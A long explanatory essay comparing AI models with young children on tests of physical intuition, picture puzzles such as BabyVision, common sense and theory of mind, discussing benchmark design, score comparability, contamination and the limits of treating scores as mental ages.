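Both the benchmark and the 2023 comparison were part of Machine Common Sense, a programme announced in 2018 by DARPA, the US defense department's research agency. One part of the programme would build a store of common knowledge by reading the web. The other would build systems that learn from experience about objects, places and agents, with the aim of matching the abilities of an 18-month-old. DARPA planned for about four years of work, starting in 2019. The comparison with 11-month-olds appeared as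 that period was ending, and the networks in it still failed tasks that infants well below the target age could pass. The programme's tests, which let researchers specify exactly what the machines couldn't do, may be its more lasting product.

### Expecting something and acting on it

A larger error at an impossible event doesn't show that a model could use its predictions. V-JEPA 2's encoder holds information about the ball in the box that its predictor doesn't use. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) similarly found that a simple classifier could predict from a VLM's internal activity whether a tower of blocks was stable, but the VLM's own answers were much less accurate. Training the VLM on other tasks with blocks didn't teach it to judge photographs of real towers.

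Young children show the same split, so this objection to comparing models with children is weaker than it seems. Neil Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors, where a wall stopped it. The top of the wall showed above the screen, so a child could see which door to open. Two-year-olds mostly chose no better than chance, although infants of a few months look longer when a ball seems to pass through a wall. Three-year-olds usually found the ball. A model that reacts to films of impossible events but can't act on them may resemble an infant in this respect and still be well behind a three-year-old.

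### How reliable the infant findings are

Many infant studies tested a few dozen babies in a single laboratory, so some of their results may be wrong. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats such studies on a large scale, reported in 2025 on its repeat of one of the most famous. In the original 2007 study, infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. The repeat tested 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories. Some watched a control version in which an inanimate object was pushed instead. Of those who watched the puppets help and hinder, 49.3% chose the helper, which is no different from chance.

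That experiment tested whether infants prefer helpers by recording which puppet they reached for. The machine tests rely on findings about whether infants expect agents to have goals, based on how long infants looked, so the failure to replicate doesn't count directly against those findings. But it shows that a well-known result about infants' social understanding can disappear in a larger sample, so benchmark designers shouldn't treat a single small study as the correct answer.

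Researchers can avoid much of this risk by showing infants the same films as the machines, as in the 2023 comparison. For objects, Garrido and colleagues also cite similar findings in apes, marine mammals, crows and chicks, and errors in a few infant studies couldn't explain all of those.

The replication problem mostly affects claims about the age at which children gain an ability. If five-month-olds turned out not to remember the box behind the screen, a model that loses track of a hidden ball within a second would compare better with a five-month-old. It would still lack an ability that older children plainly have, since they look for the ball.

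## Picture puzzles given to both children and models

From about the age of three, children can answer a question by pointing or speaking, so researchers can give children and a VLM the same puzzles and compare their scores. Chen and colleagues did this with BabyVision, the January 2026 picture test on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults averaged 94.1%. By July, one developer's table listed several models with scores between 80% and 91%. Whether those scores show that the models see nearly as well as people depends on how the models got them.

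### Where the puzzles came from

Chen and colleagues identified 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked four or five example pictures of each type and searched the internet for similar ones, collecting about 4,000. Annotators discarded pictures that relied on text or cultural knowledge. For each remaining picture, they wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of why the answer was right. Two experts then checked each question independently, and it stayed in the test only if they agreed on both the answer and the reasoning.

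This left 388 questions. About a third are multiple choice and the rest need a short answer, such as a number, so blind guessing would score roughly 10%. Several well-known models did little better, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2% and Grok 4 at 16.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second to Gemini with 34.4%.

The scores vary a lot between types of puzzle. The table shows six of the 22.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
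|---|---|---|---|
| Trace lines through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Work out the rule behind a pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Say how a solid looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |

Each type averages only about 18 questions, so these figures are rough. Still, the models did fairly well on questions where they could state a rule in words, such as "the shape makes a quarter turn each time", and badly where they had to compare outlines or picture what was behind something.

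### What the children scored

Eighty children from one school took a 20-question version of the test. Each age group (3, 6, 10 and 12) had 20 children, and they had one 45-minute class period. The 16 adults, all with university degrees, took the full test of 388 questions.

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores on the smaller version:

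| | Score on the 20 questions | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 4 |
| Three-year-olds | 40% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45% | 9 |
| Six-year-olds | 65% | 13 |
| Twelve-year-olds | 88% | 17 or 18 |

The three-year-olds got 40% of the tasks right, although Chen and colleagues write that even children of that age solve tasks like these effortlessly. Some of the children may have misunderstood the question or lost interest, so the score could understate what three-year-olds can see. Either way, the result doesn't support the claim that the models fail at things every toddler can do.

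Twenty questions are also too few to rank a model precisely. A model that could answer half of the full test would score between 30% and 70% on 96% of random 20-question samples. Chen and colleagues instead chose questions to cover a range of types, which should reduce the error, but GPT-5.2 still scored about 14 points lower on the small version than on the full one. Gemini's one-question lead over the three-year-olds therefore means very little. Its four-question gap behind the six-year-olds is better evidence of a real difference, and most models trail the six-year-olds by too much for the choice of questions to explain.

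### A puzzle that Gemini got wrong

One of the failed puzzles shows a structure made of hexagons with a white gap in it. Four pieces, labelled A to D, appear below it, and the task is to find the one that fits the gap. The answer is B, but Gemini chose D.

A person would solve the puzzle by imagining each piece in the gap. The model's written reasoning instead describes the shapes in words and compares the descriptions. In these descriptions, the bottom of the gap implies "split legs", piece A has a hexagon sticking out to the right, B has a "shoulder", C has a straight right edge, and D has a narrow "neck". Several pieces could fit a phrase like "has a shoulder", so the descriptions don't contain enough information to pick the right one.

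Chen and colleagues call this the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that VLMs translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever language can't express. The translation can keep "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge. They explain mistakes with tangled lines in the same way. In one such puzzle, three lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini described the route of each line ("goes left, down the second vertical line"), jumped to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins.

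The explanation fits these examples, but the numbers a VLM computes from the picture stay available while it reasons, so it isn't working from a caption alone. Its written reasoning looks the same whether those numbers lack the outline of the gap or contain it and the model fails to use it. The second failure would resemble that of V-JEPA 2, whose predictor barely used what its encoder held about a hidden ball.

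One way to test whether words are the main obstacle is to have models answer by drawing. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles so that image generators could mark the answer on the picture, by circling a piece or tracing a route. The best of the three they tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%. (People who checked a set of its pictures accepted 26.8% of them.) No generator solved a single maze. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the VLMs, and an image generator may lack other abilities that the puzzles need, but the results provide no evidence that models can solve the puzzles once words are removed.

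### The scores from July and August 2026

*Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its new model, includes BabyVision scores for five models that could write and run Python code during the test. In August, the Qwen AI team at Alibaba, also a Chinese company, published scores with and without code. The table shows these scores alongside some of the January scores, all on the full test.

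| Model | Without code | With code | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | | Chen and colleagues, January |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | | Chen and colleagues, January |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 81.2% | Moonshot AI, July |
| GPT-5.5 | | 83.6% | Moonshot AI, July |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7% | Moonshot AI, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9% | Moonshot AI, July |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5% | Moonshot AI, July |
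| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | | Qwen, August |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | | Qwen, August |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen, August |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen, August |
| Adults | 94.1% | | Chen and colleagues, January |

The 90.5% in the table is for a model with code and the 49.7% is for a model without it, so the two scores don't show that models improved from 50% to 90% in six months. The two Claude Opus scores, 12.6% and 81.2%, are even less comparable because the model version, the tools and the tester all differ.

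The fairest comparison over time is between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. They are the same size, and the same team tested both without code. The score rose from 28.9% to 65.7%, so models have improved a lot at these puzzles even without tools. The Qwen team's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the one Chen and colleagues got for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the Qwen team didn't run a much easier version of the test.

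A fair comparison with people should also use the scores without code, because the adults had none. On that basis, the gap between adults and the best model in the table shrank from 44 points to 28. Qwen3.8-27B's 65.7% is close to the six-year-olds' 65%, but these scores are harder to compare because the children answered 20 questions and the model answered 388.

### Solving a picture with code

Code lets a model avoid much of the looking. For the hexagon puzzle, it could write a program that does the following:

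1. Find all the white pixels that make up the gap.
2. Cut out the four pieces from the bottom of the picture.
3. Slide each piece over the gap and count the pixels that don't match.
4. Choose the piece with the fewest mismatches.

If the best position for B leaves 12 mismatched pixels and the best position for D leaves 140, the program chooses B, and the model doesn't have to describe a shoulder or a neck. A program can also solve a maze by trying every path. Tangled lines are harder, because a program that spreads along connected pixels will spread onto another line at each crossing unless the lines have different colors.

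In Moonshot AI's table, access to Python roughly doubled all five models' scores on ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture questions, adding 17 to 23 points. It added only 1.6 to 5.3 points on MMMU-Pro, a version of the college-level exam. Code helps much more when the hard part is seeing detail than when it is knowing the subject.

Models also differ in how well they use code. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B score almost the same without it, but code adds 6 points for one and 20 for the other. Using tools more doesn't guarantee a better result. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent test from November, models interpret scientific images with access to code and image-inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT's 59%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three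 attempts. Scientific images require expert knowledge as well as good vision, so the test doesn't directly measure a child's skills, but the results show that code hasn't made reading pictures easy for models in general.

Whether code counts as cheating depends on what we want to know. An employer who needs someone to check technical drawings won't mind if a program does the measuring. And to write the program, the model still has to detect the gap and roughly locate the pieces. But we can't tell from a high score with code whether a model has the visual abilities that Chen and colleagues said were missing, or what it would do when there is no time to write a program, as when a robot has to catch a falling cup.

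### Better vision or more practice

Qwen3.8-27B does much better than Qwen3.6-27B, and code can't be the reason because neither model was using it. The newer model may be better at perceiving images. If so, we would expect it to score higher on other picture tests too.

| Test, without code | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9% | 65.7% | 36.8 points |
| Charts in scientific papers (CharXiv) | 78.4% | 83.7% | 5.3 points |
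| Reasoning for acting in the physical world (ERQA) | 62.5% | 65.5% | 3.0 points |
| Real-world pictures (RealWorldQA) | 84.1% | 85.9% | 1.8 points |

The improvement is much larger on BabyVision than on the other tests. Two of the others had less room to improve, but ERQA had plenty. The newer model also improved from 63.9% to 84.3% at operating a computer from what is on the screen, which may partly reflect better vision as well as better planning. I suspect most of the gain on BabyVision came from training on similar puzzles, but Qwen's published scores aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

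Chen and colleagues tried such training themselves. They collected 1,400 more puzzles and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model, going through the puzzles 18 times. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved at most kinds of puzzle, but its score on following lines and routes fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers think that score fell because the training encourages longer written reasoning, which is little help in following a line.

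This was a small experiment with a weak model, so it doesn't show how much a large company could gain. A program can generate any number of mazes and block stacks with known answers, which makes these puzzles well suited to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggested that further progress may need new designs that keep visual information throughout the reasoning. But Qwen3.8 builds on the same basic design as Qwen3.5, so a large improvement was apparently possible without a new one.

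Practice affects what we can infer from a score, though it isn't necessarily a flaw in the result. Children get better at mazes by doing mazes, and some of the puzzles in BabyVision are modelled on textbooks that exist to give them that practice. But a six-year-old who gets 65% without ever having seen this kind of puzzle can probably also find a matching sock or see which block is holding up a tower. A model that has practised on thousands of hexagon puzzles may be able to do only those.

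Contamination is a more serious worry. The pictures came from the internet, and Chen and colleagues released the questions in January, so later models may have trained on some of the answers. The BabyVision team also included employees of Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so the scores from July and August aren't independent. Their involvement isn't evidence that either company trained on the test.

A fresh set of puzzles would help detect contamination, but only if people took it too. The 1,400 training puzzles came from nearly the same procedure as BabyVision, yet the small Qwen model scored 34.2% on them before any training and 13.1% on BabyVision. A new set could easily be 20 points harder or easier than BabyVision, which would hide the effect of contamination or falsely suggest one.

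Moonshot AI does report scores on a less familiar test of basic visual perception, PerceptionBench, which it made for its own use. The same five models scored between 47.2% and 59.7%. This suggests that their visual perception is worse than their BabyVision scores indicate, but the evidence is weak because the models took PerceptionBench without code and the announcement gives no human scores to show how hard the test is.

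### Which skills belong to early childhood

Much of BabyVision tests skills that develop at school age. Counting hidden blocks, folding a flat pattern into a cube and finding the shortest route on a metro map are tasks for older children, and children's average score was still rising between the ages of six and twelve. Finding the odd shape out is closer to what a child can do by five. A model's total score combines both kinds of skill, so it could rise by 20 points without any improvement on the early ones.

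KiVA, a 2024 test by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, compares models with younger children, aged three to five. It shows an everyday object before and after a change, such as in color, size, number or orientation. The child or model has to say what changed, then how it changed, and then apply the same change to a different object. The models could often say what had changed, but were worse than the children at the later steps. The models tested included GPT-4V and OpenAI's o1, which are now so old that the result is weak evidence about current models.

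LEVANTE-bench has data from 1,547 children, far more than BabyVision, but they are aged 5 to 12, so it too mostly measures school-age skills. The choice of models matters just as much. The 52% score on ChildBench, another test based on children's abilities, came from a small model with 7 billion parameters that had extra training, so it doesn't show how well the best systems perform.

### Why a score doesn't give a model an age

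Reports on these tests often put a model at the level of a child of a certain age. The idea of a mental age comes from early intelligence tests, in which a child who passed the items that a typical six-year-old passes had a mental age of six. A child's mental age is informative because children's different abilities develop over the same years. If a child solves puzzles like a typical three-year-old, you can make a decent guess about how the child talks, walks and gets on with other children.

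None of those guesses would work for a model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored close to the three-year-olds on 20 puzzles and 92.8% on a college-level exam. Even among tests that use pictures, a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. In Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than half as much as Qwen3.6-27B on BabyVision but higher on operating a computer (72.7% to 63.9%), the opposite of what someone would expect from treating the puzzle scores as mental ages.

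The method also implies absurd rates of growth. The January scores put the best model's equivalent age between three and six. Claude Fable 5's 90.5% in July would put its equivalent age above twelve, though that estimate might be several years lower if the model couldn't use Python.

Comparing mistakes is more informative than comparing totals, and LEVANTE-bench does this as well. Suppose 100 children and 100 runs of a model answer the hexagon puzzle, with these invented results:

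| Answer | Children | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 |
| B (correct) | 40 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 20 |
| D | 45 | 20 |

The children and the model both score 40%, but most of the children who got it wrong chose D. They seem to have seen the rough shape and missed a detail, perhaps because D looks like the correct answer, B, at a glance. The model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, as they would be if it had recognised the right piece some of the time and guessed the rest. A teacher could help the children by telling them to look more carefully at the edges, but that advice wouldn't help the model if it couldn't see the edges.

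## Tests of common sense and of understanding other minds

A five-year-old knows that soup won't stay in a colander, and that a friend who has left the room can't see what happens there. Researchers call this knowledge common sense. It covers how objects behave, how long things take, and what people want and believe, and picture puzzles hardly test it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes it as what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, excluding most of what children learn from books.

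### Why common sense resisted programming

People rarely state common sense because they assume that everyone has it, so early programmers could not copy it from books. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand. Its staff have since entered millions of statements in a logical language that a computer can reason with.

Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explained in 2015 why such work is hard. Researchers only partly understand some of the subjects, such as how people deal with each other. Most everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain. For example, a rule that dropped cups break needs exceptions for plastic cups, thick carpets and people with quick hands. A few situations come up all the time, but a vast number come up rarely, so a hand-written collection will always have gaps.

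A language model doesn't need common sense written into it by hand, because it picks up whatever its training text states or implies. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how much it has learned.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
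- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Because only one word changes, a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one of the two right. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast" in a sentence where a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. He named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a pair like this in his 1972 thesis.

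On the Winograd Schema Challenge, guessing scores 50% and people score about 95%. For several years machines did little better than guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 competition scored 58% on similar questions about pronouns. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on such questions had reached 90.1%.

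Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped build the test, concluded that this success did not show common sense. Some of the sentences were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof just because people often write about repairing roofs. Annotators found 37 such sentences among 273. Models' scores dropped significantly when other researchers removed clues of this kind and scored the answers more strictly.

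Even if a model had passed the test fairly, the result might not have meant much, because a model trained on pronoun questions might be able to use its knowledge only for pronouns. A person who knows how things fit into containers can also use that knowledge to pack a bag or follow a film. Kocijan and colleagues say they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense for this task because people use it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence.

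The part of their argument about narrow training is now dated. They suggested that better tests might ask for free-form answers about a long document, or have the machine follow spoken or written instructions for a new task. Current language models do both without special training for each task. But a high score on any short test can still come from a method that wouldn't work outside it.

### SimpleBench

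SimpleBench is a newer attempt to find written questions that ordinary people answer better than language models do. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and tricks of wording. In an invented example of this kind of question, Tom puts three marbles into a paper bag with a fist-sized hole in the bottom, carries it upstairs and adds two more, and the reader is asked how many marbles are in the bag. The marbles would fall through the hole, so the addition that most of the text suggests is irrelevant.

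| | Score on SimpleBench |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google, 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic, 2026) | 81.9% |
| People without specialist knowledge | 83.7% |

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still presents the test as something people do better than any model. The remaining gap of 1.8 points is about four questions, and the human score comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, took only some of the questions. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 8 points, an average over nine people is uncertain by almost 3 points. The scores therefore can't show whether people are still ahead.

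SimpleBench also provides little information about young children, because its questions are for people with a high-school education and a five-year-old would probably get many of them wrong. The questions test alertness as well as knowledge, so someone who gets the marble question wrong may know that marbles fall through holes but not have noticed that the hole mattered.

### The false-belief task

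Theory of mind is the understanding that other people have beliefs and wishes, which may differ from one's own or from the facts. Psychologists often test it with a story about a boy called Maxi. In the version in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, she moves it to a green one. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

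Most children start to answer correctly at about four. Younger children tend to say the green cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. In a related task, an experimenter shows a child a container with a misleading label and asks what another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains.

The task works because the facts and the character's belief lead to different answers. But a child or a model could pass by always naming the first hiding place. Good experiments therefore include stories in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so he has a true belief and will look in the green cupboard. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) gives a model credit for a false-belief story only if it also gets the matching true-belief story right.

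### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind might have emerged in language models. In one of his test stories, a container full of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves ice cream or jam. The answer is jam, because she is delighted by what she thinks is inside.

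GPT-4 solved 90% of such theory-of-mind tasks, according to Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Kosinski used control stories to rule out simple shortcuts. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, acknowledge these controls but want researchers to rule out more alternative explanations, including learned associations, as is done in animal studies.

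The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. If the container is transparent, for example, Anna can see the ice cream, so the correct answer changes from jam to ice cream. GPT-3.5 still gave jam, the word on the label, a probability of 95%. When other researchers tried this change on a larger set of stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

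GPT-4 did very well on some tests that look harder. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested it on nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 scored higher than adults on questions with six levels of nesting, yet the same model failed to conclude that Anna would see the ice cream.

### How people do on the altered stories

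Ullman's argument depends on people finding the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models both scored near 100% on standard false-belief stories, including new ones with the same logic, so the models had probably not just memorised the answers. The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who were given those stories also failed on half of the alterations.

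People don't score 100% on every version of the standard task either. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), they answered 82.7% of the questions in line with the character's beliefs, compared with 74.5% for the largest model. A model's mistakes are therefore hard to interpret without scores from people who read the same stories. People and models may also fail the same story for different reasons. One might follow the familiar plot, while the other might overlook that people can see through glass.

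Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models recognise social blunders. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't say. When they asked whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. It could make the inference but had answered the first question too cautiously.

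Meta's Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with a score that overstated its ability. It did better than people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know things regardless of what the story said.

### Reasoning models and the altered stories

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested several of these models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026). They wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes, two for each of seven types, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The table gives the share of available points each model earned.

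| Model | Moved object, transparent container (2 stories) | Moved object, "on" instead of "in" (2 stories) | Other changes (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0% | 85% |

The models handled most of the changes, and reasoning helped Claude. But nearly all the models failed completely when a character could see the moved object on returning. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest.

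de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the transparent containers, which is that a model trained only on language has never seen one. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and Claude were also trained on pictures.

Ambiguous questions may also partly explain the errors. Adu might well glance first at the chest, where he left the flower, so a careful reader could give Claude's answer. Two stories of each type are too few to rule this out, and the comparison has no scores from people. People might fail some of these stories too, given how they did on Ullman's alterations.

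De Haan and colleagues also compiled results from larger tests of slightly older models. In one, FANToM, people join and leave a conversation, and the model has to keep track of who knows what. It gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this 11.1% of the time and o1-preview 44.4%.

On a reworded version of the moved-object task, the models' scores depended heavily on whether the character's belief was true:

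| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |

A test with only false-belief stories would have made o1-preview look perfect. Its low score on the true-belief stories suggests that it predicted characters would be wrong even when the story gave them the facts. More reasoning did not reliably fix this. As the reasoning-effort setting went from low to high, o1's score on the true-belief stories rose from 37% to 49%, while o3-mini's fell from 65.5% to 28.5%.

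### Predicting what someone will do

People use beliefs to predict and explain behavior, so a model with a theory of mind should be able to do the same. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this with a character who must choose between a closed box of fruit beside him and a covered basket of fruit about 50 steps away. The researchers varied which fruit he liked, what he believed each container held and what it actually held, which gave 243 combinations. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes.

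GPT-4o's predictions were closer to those of a program that weighs beliefs, wishes and effort than to those of simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer container. Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the story about fruit with one about a film festival, where one film started in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each combination of beliefs and wishes about fruit had an exact counterpart for films. If GPT-4o had been applying one general theory, its predictions for the two stories should have matched closely. The correlation was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

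They also asked GPT-4o to infer the character's beliefs and wishes from what he did. Its conclusions about his beliefs agreed fairly well across the two stories (0.78), but those about his wishes hardly agreed (0.18). Its predictions were also often inconsistent with its own explanations.

The study is good evidence that doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on a similar one. It is weaker evidence about current models, because Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The two stories may also be less alike than their similar logic makes them seem. Someone who would walk 50 steps for an apple might refuse to wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance.

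A model can also hold information about a character's belief without using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models, in which simple classifiers could read both the character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' internal activity. Even these small models thus distinguished what a character believed from what was true. Yet models that can answer questions about a belief don't always act on it.

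### Memorised patterns or slips

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. A tired adult who misreads the story about Anna still has a theory of mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that the distinction also applies to models. A model may answer correctly by relying on memorised patterns without having the ability being tested, or it may have the ability and still slip.

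Researchers often excuse people's errors as slips but count models' errors as proof that the models lack the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias under the name "anthropofabulation". But it would be just as unfair to excuse every error a model makes.

When GPT-4 answers that Anna loves jam even though she can see the ice cream, it may be repeating the ending it learned from similar stories. Or it may be able to reason about beliefs and have missed a step. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer. To test which is right, researchers can add the missing step without making the story any more like the familiar version. This should help a model that missed the step, but not one that is only repeating a familiar ending.

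Pi and colleagues ran this experiment with 14 stories about transparent containers, giving each version to the model 20 times. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
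| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so the problem wasn't just understanding the word "transparent". This also counts against the idea that it failed because it had never seen a transparent container. It did much better when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows show that making the story longer, or mentioning something else about her state of mind, would not have helped as much.

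A model that only repeated familiar endings shouldn't have improved from 20% to 90%. But the added sentence nearly gives away the answer. It also supplies a step that is part of understanding other people, since anyone who knows that people learn about things by looking at them will assume that Anna recognises ice cream when she sees it. Pi and colleagues reasonably conclude that these models did more than match patterns, but were less reliable than people at reasoning about minds.

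The same edits could be tried on people and on current reasoning models. If people also improved most when told that Anna recognised the contents, their mistakes would probably have the same cause as GPT-4's. If they improved when told only that she looked, GPT-4 would be missing a step that people make automatically.

### Written stories and toddlers

Nearly all of these tests use written stories, which suits language models because the writer has already picked out what matters, such as who left the room and what the label said. A child watching real events has to notice these things among everything else going on.

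A three-year-old who fails a false-belief task, by contrast, could know more about other minds than the answer shows, especially since infants already seem to expect people to pursue goals. To pass the usual version of Maxi's story, a child has to follow several events, understand a question about where Maxi will look, and say or point to the answer. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* cites evidence that children do better on false-belief tasks once they have learned negation, verbs such as "think", and sentences with another sentence inside them. Learning to talk about beliefs may help children understand them, or it may just help them understand the question.

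A fairer comparison would show the child and the model the same silent film of someone hiding chocolate, leaving and coming back. The child could answer by pointing to a cupboard, and the model by marking one on the last frame.

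## Learning something new from a few tries

Children can pick up new things quickly. A four-year-old who watches two rounds of snap can often join in the third. Some AI systems now learn new rules about as quickly as adults, but they don't always keep what they have learned, and they start with far more training than any child.

### Learning in a prompt and learning in the weights

If a prompt defines "fep" as "do it three times" and then gives the instruction "jump fep", a current language model will answer "jump jump jump". This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that normally stay fixed after release. A child who has learned the card game snap can still play it the next week, but the model needs the definition of "fep" again in each new conversation to interpret it correctly.

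Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on a puzzle's own examples just before the model answers.

A test of in-context learning measures how quickly a trained model can adapt, but not how much experience the model needed to become so adaptable.

### Letters, invented words and Atari games

Omniglot is one of three older tests that were once good examples of what machines couldn't do. It is the collection of handwritten characters used in Lake's experiment on recognising a new character from one example. When Lake and his co-authors reviewed progress in 2019, networks had improved a lot at recognition, partly by training on more alphabets, but less at the other tasks, such as dividing a character into strokes or inventing a new one in the style of an alphabet. Most of these networks adjusted their weights while training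 on those alphabets, then kept the weights fixed when given a new character.

In 2023, Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether a network could combine new words as people do. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability. Participants saw examples like these, in which invented words stand for colored circles:

- "dax" means red
- "wif" means green
- "dax fep" means red, red, red

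People then had to work out combinations they hadn't seen, such as "wif fep", which means green, green, green. They got about 81% of the answers right. A small network did about as well and made similar mistakes, while GPT-4 got at most 58%.

Lake and Baroni had trained their network on a long series of similar puzzles. The words meant something different each time, so the network could succeed only by working out their meanings from each puzzle's examples. It learned to combine new words in context, but only after a great deal of training that changed its weights. It still failed at kinds of combination it had not practised, such as much longer sequences.

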